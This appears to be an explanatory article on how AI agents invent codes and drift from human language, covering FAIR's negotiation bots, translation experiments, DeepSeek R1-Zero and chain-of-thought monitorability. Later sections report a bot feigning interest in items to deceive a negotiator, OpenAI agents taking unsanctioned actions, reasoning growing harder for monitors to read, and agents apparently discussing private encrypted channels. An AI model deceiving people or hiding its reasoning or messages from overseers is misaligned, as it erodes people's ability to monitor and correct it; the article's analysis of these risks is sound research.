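In the first version, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a name for the object. Some objects had several names. The pair 14 and 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did the pair 40 and 1.

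The second version seemed to have exactly the right number of symbols, three for the kinds of property and twelve for their values, but the agents used them differently. Q-BOT used its first symbol to name both properties it needed, so that X, for example, meant "style and shape". A-BOT then had only 16 combinations of values to distinguish. It used its two answers together to identify one of them, and the second answer had no meaning of its own.

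For the third version, Kottur and colleagues cut A-BOT's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. A-BOT could no longer tell the first question from the second, so a given answer to a given question had to mean the same thing in both rounds, and the code became compositional. For example, if the object was a filled red square and Q-BOT needed its shape and colour, Q-BOT sent Y and got 2 (square), then sent X and got 4 (red). Most of the remaining mistakes came from A-BOT answering the right question incorrectly. The researchers made the two changes together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

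To read this code, the researchers drew a tree of all 144 possible conversations and sorted the objects and tasks by the conversation they led to. If every object that led to Y, 1, X, 1 was a blue triangle, they could work out what those symbols meant. They repeated the analysis at earlier points in training to see when each meaning appeared.

Kottur and colleagues concluded that most of the invented codes were effective but "decidedly not interpretable or compositional". So when Batra answered the headlines a few weeks later, he was right that researchers knew about agents inventing codes. But his own group had just shown that researchers often couldn't read those codes unless they first restricted the agents. The unreadable codes did no harm in a game with 64 objects, since the agents had nothing else to communicate about.

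It is less clear why limits on memory help. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of five shapes in five colours. An agent that memorises a name for every combination has to store 25 items, while one with separate words for shapes and colours needs only ten. Larger networks should therefore be more likely to memorise. In the experiments, the smallest networks could solve the task only when messages were long enough for a compositional code. The researchers also expected networks above a certain size to memorise instead, but they didn't find such a limit.

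### Can researchers read the codes now?

Newer methods automate part of the decoding. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a method that groups an agent's messages by a property of the images they describe, such as the first shape. An algorithm then looks for positions where the symbol is always the same within a group but differs between groups. Such a symbol is probably related to the property.

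The algorithm worked fairly well on simple pictures of two shapes. In one code, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed, and the other three carried information about the shapes. None indicated how the shapes were arranged, which helps explain why the agents picked the right picture only 24% of the time. Agents that described photographs of people, animals and round objects were right about 95% of the time, but their messages were much harder to break down. One string of symbols corresponded to "skateboarding", but no part of it had a separate meaning. The algorithm can find only meanings on a list of properties that people give it, so it would miss the nameless visual features that Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents apparently used.

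In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues tried to translate whole messages into English. They trained a translation system on agents' messages about photographs and a separate collection of English captions, without telling it which caption went with which message. The translations often named the main objects but missed details, and some added things that weren't in the picture, such as a mouse. On a measure of how well a text matches an image, the best set of translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of random messages and 0.29 for human captions. Fluent translations can therefore give the false impression that researchers have understood a code. Each training run also produced a different code, and when the message about an image translated well in one run, the message about that image was no more likely to translate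 well in another.

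## Why the negotiation bots drifted from English, and when drift matters

Most agents in the earlier research began with meaningless symbols, but Facebook's negotiation bots first learned English from human conversations and later moved away from it. Researchers use the term "language drift" for a model's departure from the human language it has learned when further training rewards only success at a task.

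### Why the reward didn't hold English in place

Each practice negotiation ended with a score between 0 and 10. Lewis and colleagues subtracted the average score so far and used the difference to change how likely the bot was to write each of its words again. In simplified form, the push on each word was:

push = 0.95^d × (score − average score)

Here d is the number of words from that point to the end of the conversation, so later words get a stronger push. Suppose the average score is 5 and the bot scores 8. Its last word gets a push of 3, and a word ten places earlier gets 1.8, so both become more likely in similar situations. If the bot scored 2 instead, the pushes would be −3 and −1.8. The formula doesn't account for grammar or whether a person could understand the message.

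Suppose Bob and Alice have to divide one hat and one ball, and the hat is valuable to Bob. In English, Bob asks for the "hat", and both bots enter a division that gives it to him. If both bots swap the two words, Bob asks for the "ball", Alice treats this as a request for the hat, and they enter the same division. They also get the same scores, so training doesn't favor English. But if only Bob swaps the words, the entries conflict and both bots score zero. Training therefore rewards each bot for matching its partner's usage, whether or not that usage is English.

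Two bots can drift from English in small steps because each adapts to the other's latest habits, though they are unlikely to both swap the meanings of two words at the same moment. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) explain that speakers and listeners that learn at the same time can "co-adapt to pair-specific policies" that differ from what people learn.

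### FAIR's two remedies

FAIR's first remedy was to train the bot with a fixed partner, a copy of the model that imitated people. This partner would misunderstand a bot that swapped "hat" and "ball", as in the example where Bob swapped them alone. The second remedy was to follow every four reinforcement updates with one supervised update, in which the bot again learned to imitate human conversations. A fixed partner discourages only changes that lead to worse deals, while imitation also corrects odd wording that doesn't lower the score.

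The table shows how the bots did with these remedies. Each pair of scores gives the bot's average first and its opponent's second. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human messages. Lower perplexity means the model is closer to human text. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model was about as uncertain as if choosing between 5.47 equally likely words.

| Bot | Against the imitation bot | Against people | Deals reached with people | Perplexity |
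|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 77% | 5.47 |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67% | 5.86 |
| With simulated continuations | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72% | not given |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57% | not given |

Reinforcement learning raised perplexity by only 7%, and Lewis and colleagues say some of that increase may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. They give no such figures for the pair that learned together, so the paper doesn't show how far Bob and Alice drifted or how well they negotiated.

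The bot with reinforcement learning did much better against the imitation bot but scored slightly less against people, because a third of those negotiations failed. The bots that pursued a high score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation bot, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Training against a fixed partner can therefore keep a bot from drifting away from English without preparing it well to negotiate with people.

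Two of the FAIR researchers, Yarats and Lewis, soon found a cleaner solution. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2017), they split the model into one part that chose what to say and another that put it into words, and they applied reinforcement learning only to the first. The bot's scores improved, and its language stayed close to human usage because the part that produced the wording never changed.

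### Was it a more efficient language?

Several writers explained the drift as a search for efficiency. According to IBTimes' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language*, the program found that "it could work quicker if it bypassed our linguistic hurdles". Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots "received points for efficiency". Kahn wrote in 2026 that the apparent gibberish "actually conveyed meaning efficiently".

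FAIR's paper doesn't support these claims. The bots received points for the items they won, and the reward had no separate term for brevity. The famous exchange wasn't brief either. Alice's line about the balls has about 20 words, when "I don't want the balls" would have been enough. People in FAIR's dataset averaged 7.6 words per turn.

Kahn also translates one of Bob's lines, "i i can i i i everything else", as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". He gives no source, and the FAIR paper mentions the divergence without decoding any of the drifted messages. Testing the translation would require comparing how many times Bob wrote "i" with the items it received over many negotiations. The Register printed the lines without the items, their values or the final deal.

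The repetition may have a more mundane explanation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two translation programs together and found that one kept sending the same word because its reward did not favor ending the message.

The drifted messages may not even have carried much information. The sexton and Revere wanted the same outcome, but each negotiation bot was rewarded only for its own points. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this difference matters. Its agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries in a game based on FAIR's, but they communicated in symbols with no preset meaning instead of English.

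When each agent received only its own points, most messages were a single symbol repeated. Cao and colleagues trained another program to work out the agents' private values from their messages. It got 25% of the second agent's values right, compared with 20% for guessing. When the agents shared the sum of their points, it got 81% right. The self-interested agents reached 75% of the best possible joint score with the symbols and 77% without them. For the agents that shared their points, the symbols raised the joint score from 95% to 99%.

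Alice's repeated "to me" wasn't necessarily meaningless, though it looks a little like the self-interested agents' messages. Alice and Bob began with words that already carried information, and both scored zero if they entered different divisions of the items. In Cao's game, by contrast, an agent could accept its partner's latest proposal without seeing it, so two agents could make a deal without interpreting any messages.

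### A child becomes a "punk"

Lee and colleagues chose translation because it let them measure drift. One program translated French image captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The team then trained them together and rewarded the first program when its English helped the second produce the right German, whether or not the English was good.

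The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One French program came to write "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Its partner translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" into a correct German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. No training text had linked "punk" with "child", so the pair had changed the word's meaning themselves, as Bob and Alice do in the example with the hat and the ball.

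Most of the improvement in German did not depend on drift. When the team kept the French program fixed and trained only its partner, the German score still rose to 22.4, and the English stayed as it was.

Lee and colleagues then let both programs learn but added a reward for sentences that a separate language model rated as likely English. In one version, this brought the English score back to 25.1 and raised the German score to 27.7. But a sentence can be good English and still have the wrong meaning. The researchers give the example of "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion. They therefore also rewarded English that matched the photograph the caption described, which raised the scores to 26.2 and 27.9. In this experiment, the programs produced better German when they were rewarded for keeping to English than when they were free to drift.

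### Drift inside a single model

A model can also drift without a partner. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The same network writes the reasoning and uses it, so how it writes and how it reads can change together, much as the two negotiation bots changed together when both were learning.

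For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. If 80 out of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.8. When DeepSeek tested a smaller model without the reward, its language became steadily more mixed. With the reward, the language remained stable, mathematics results were about the same, and coding results were slightly worse. This reward would not have caught the translation programs' new use of "punk", because "punk" is an English word.

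In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that supervised learning limits how far a model can drift, whereas a reward that depends only on correct answers sets no limit. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The second proof doesn't show that a model's reasoning must become harder to read as the model improves, because it defines drift so broadly that it includes the model's answers as well as its reasoning. By this definition, a model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would have drifted infinitely far, because people do make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, which would mean that the words had changed their meaning. That is plausible for some problems,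 but it doesn't establish how much less readable a given improvement would make the reasoning.

The experiments used three small models and a set of school math problems. Other models predicted each model's answer from part of its reasoning. Two of the three models' answers were harder to predict after reinforcement learning than after supervised learning. The third model, which could already solve many of the problems before training, showed almost no difference. Copies of the two drifting models from separate training runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning, so a closely related model may not be a reliable interpreter. The drift was much milder than in some large models.

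### When people need to read the messages

Drift did little harm in a game about hats and balls, but it matters more now that developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught these actions if it had been running. In a report on another case, the company printed "plain-language interpretations" next to its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to understand the original.

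OpenAI also reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. Language drift is only one possible cause of this decline. Astra, for example, can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from researchers at Google, proposes separate measures for whether people can follow the text and whether it covers the reasoning the task required.

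Even readable reasoning can be a poor guide to which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each step in a model's reasoning changed its chance of success. They then trained another model to identify the important steps from the text. It succeeded only partly, and did worse when the answer was correct.

### Warwick's warning and Lewis's reply

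In 2017, the British robotics professor Kevin Warwick told the Sun, "We do not know what these bots are saying," in remarks that IBTimes reprinted. He imagined one military robot proposing an action and another agreeing to it. He exaggerated the danger of FAIR's experiment, but his warning is more relevant to agents that can act and whose messages people can't read.

Mike Lewis told Snopes that AI systems always pursue the goals people gave them. This addresses the fear that Bob and Alice had acquired goals of their own, but not Warwick's concern, because a robot could pursue the goal its makers set by means they would not have approved.

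In a mild example from FAIR's own paper, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. The bot first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books too and kept the hats, earning the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of such feigned interest and concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

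"Deceive" may overstate what the bot did. It simulated possible conversations and picked messages that tended to lead to high scores, which doesn't require any idea of what the other person believes. But its request for the books was still misleading, and it served the goal the researchers had set.

The bot made this request in plain English, so preventing drift would not have prevented the deception. English did make the deception easier to detect, because the researchers could compare the request with the bot's list of values. If the messages had drifted, the researchers would first have had to work out that the bot was asking for books.

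### Moltbook

In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, appeared to discuss setting up encrypted channels, and some news sites again warned of a secret language. Batra told Kahn that people were again seeing intentions in things that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". The agents ran on language models trained on science fiction and on forums where people often ask to continue a conversation in private. The training data probably also included news stories about Bob and Alice.

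A researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist.

Kahn adds that the models on Moltbook were no longer in training. Bob and Alice changed as they negotiated, but a deployed model's internal numbers normally stay fixed, so rewards can't gradually shift its language away from English while it posts. Deployed models could still form new conventions, since the language models in the naming game agreed on a letter using only a record of their recent interactions. A model may also have drifted during training, before its release. Kahn calls reinforcement learning a tiny part of these models' training, whereas Sullivan and Koller credit it with most of the recent gains in reasoning.

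Drawing on his interview with Batra, Kahn ends by warning about future agents that might learn continuously through reinforcement learning. If such agents had to cooperate, he writes, they might well develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to decipher and monitor. FAIR kept its bots close to English partly by preventing one of them from learning, which would not be an option if all the agents were meant to keep learning.
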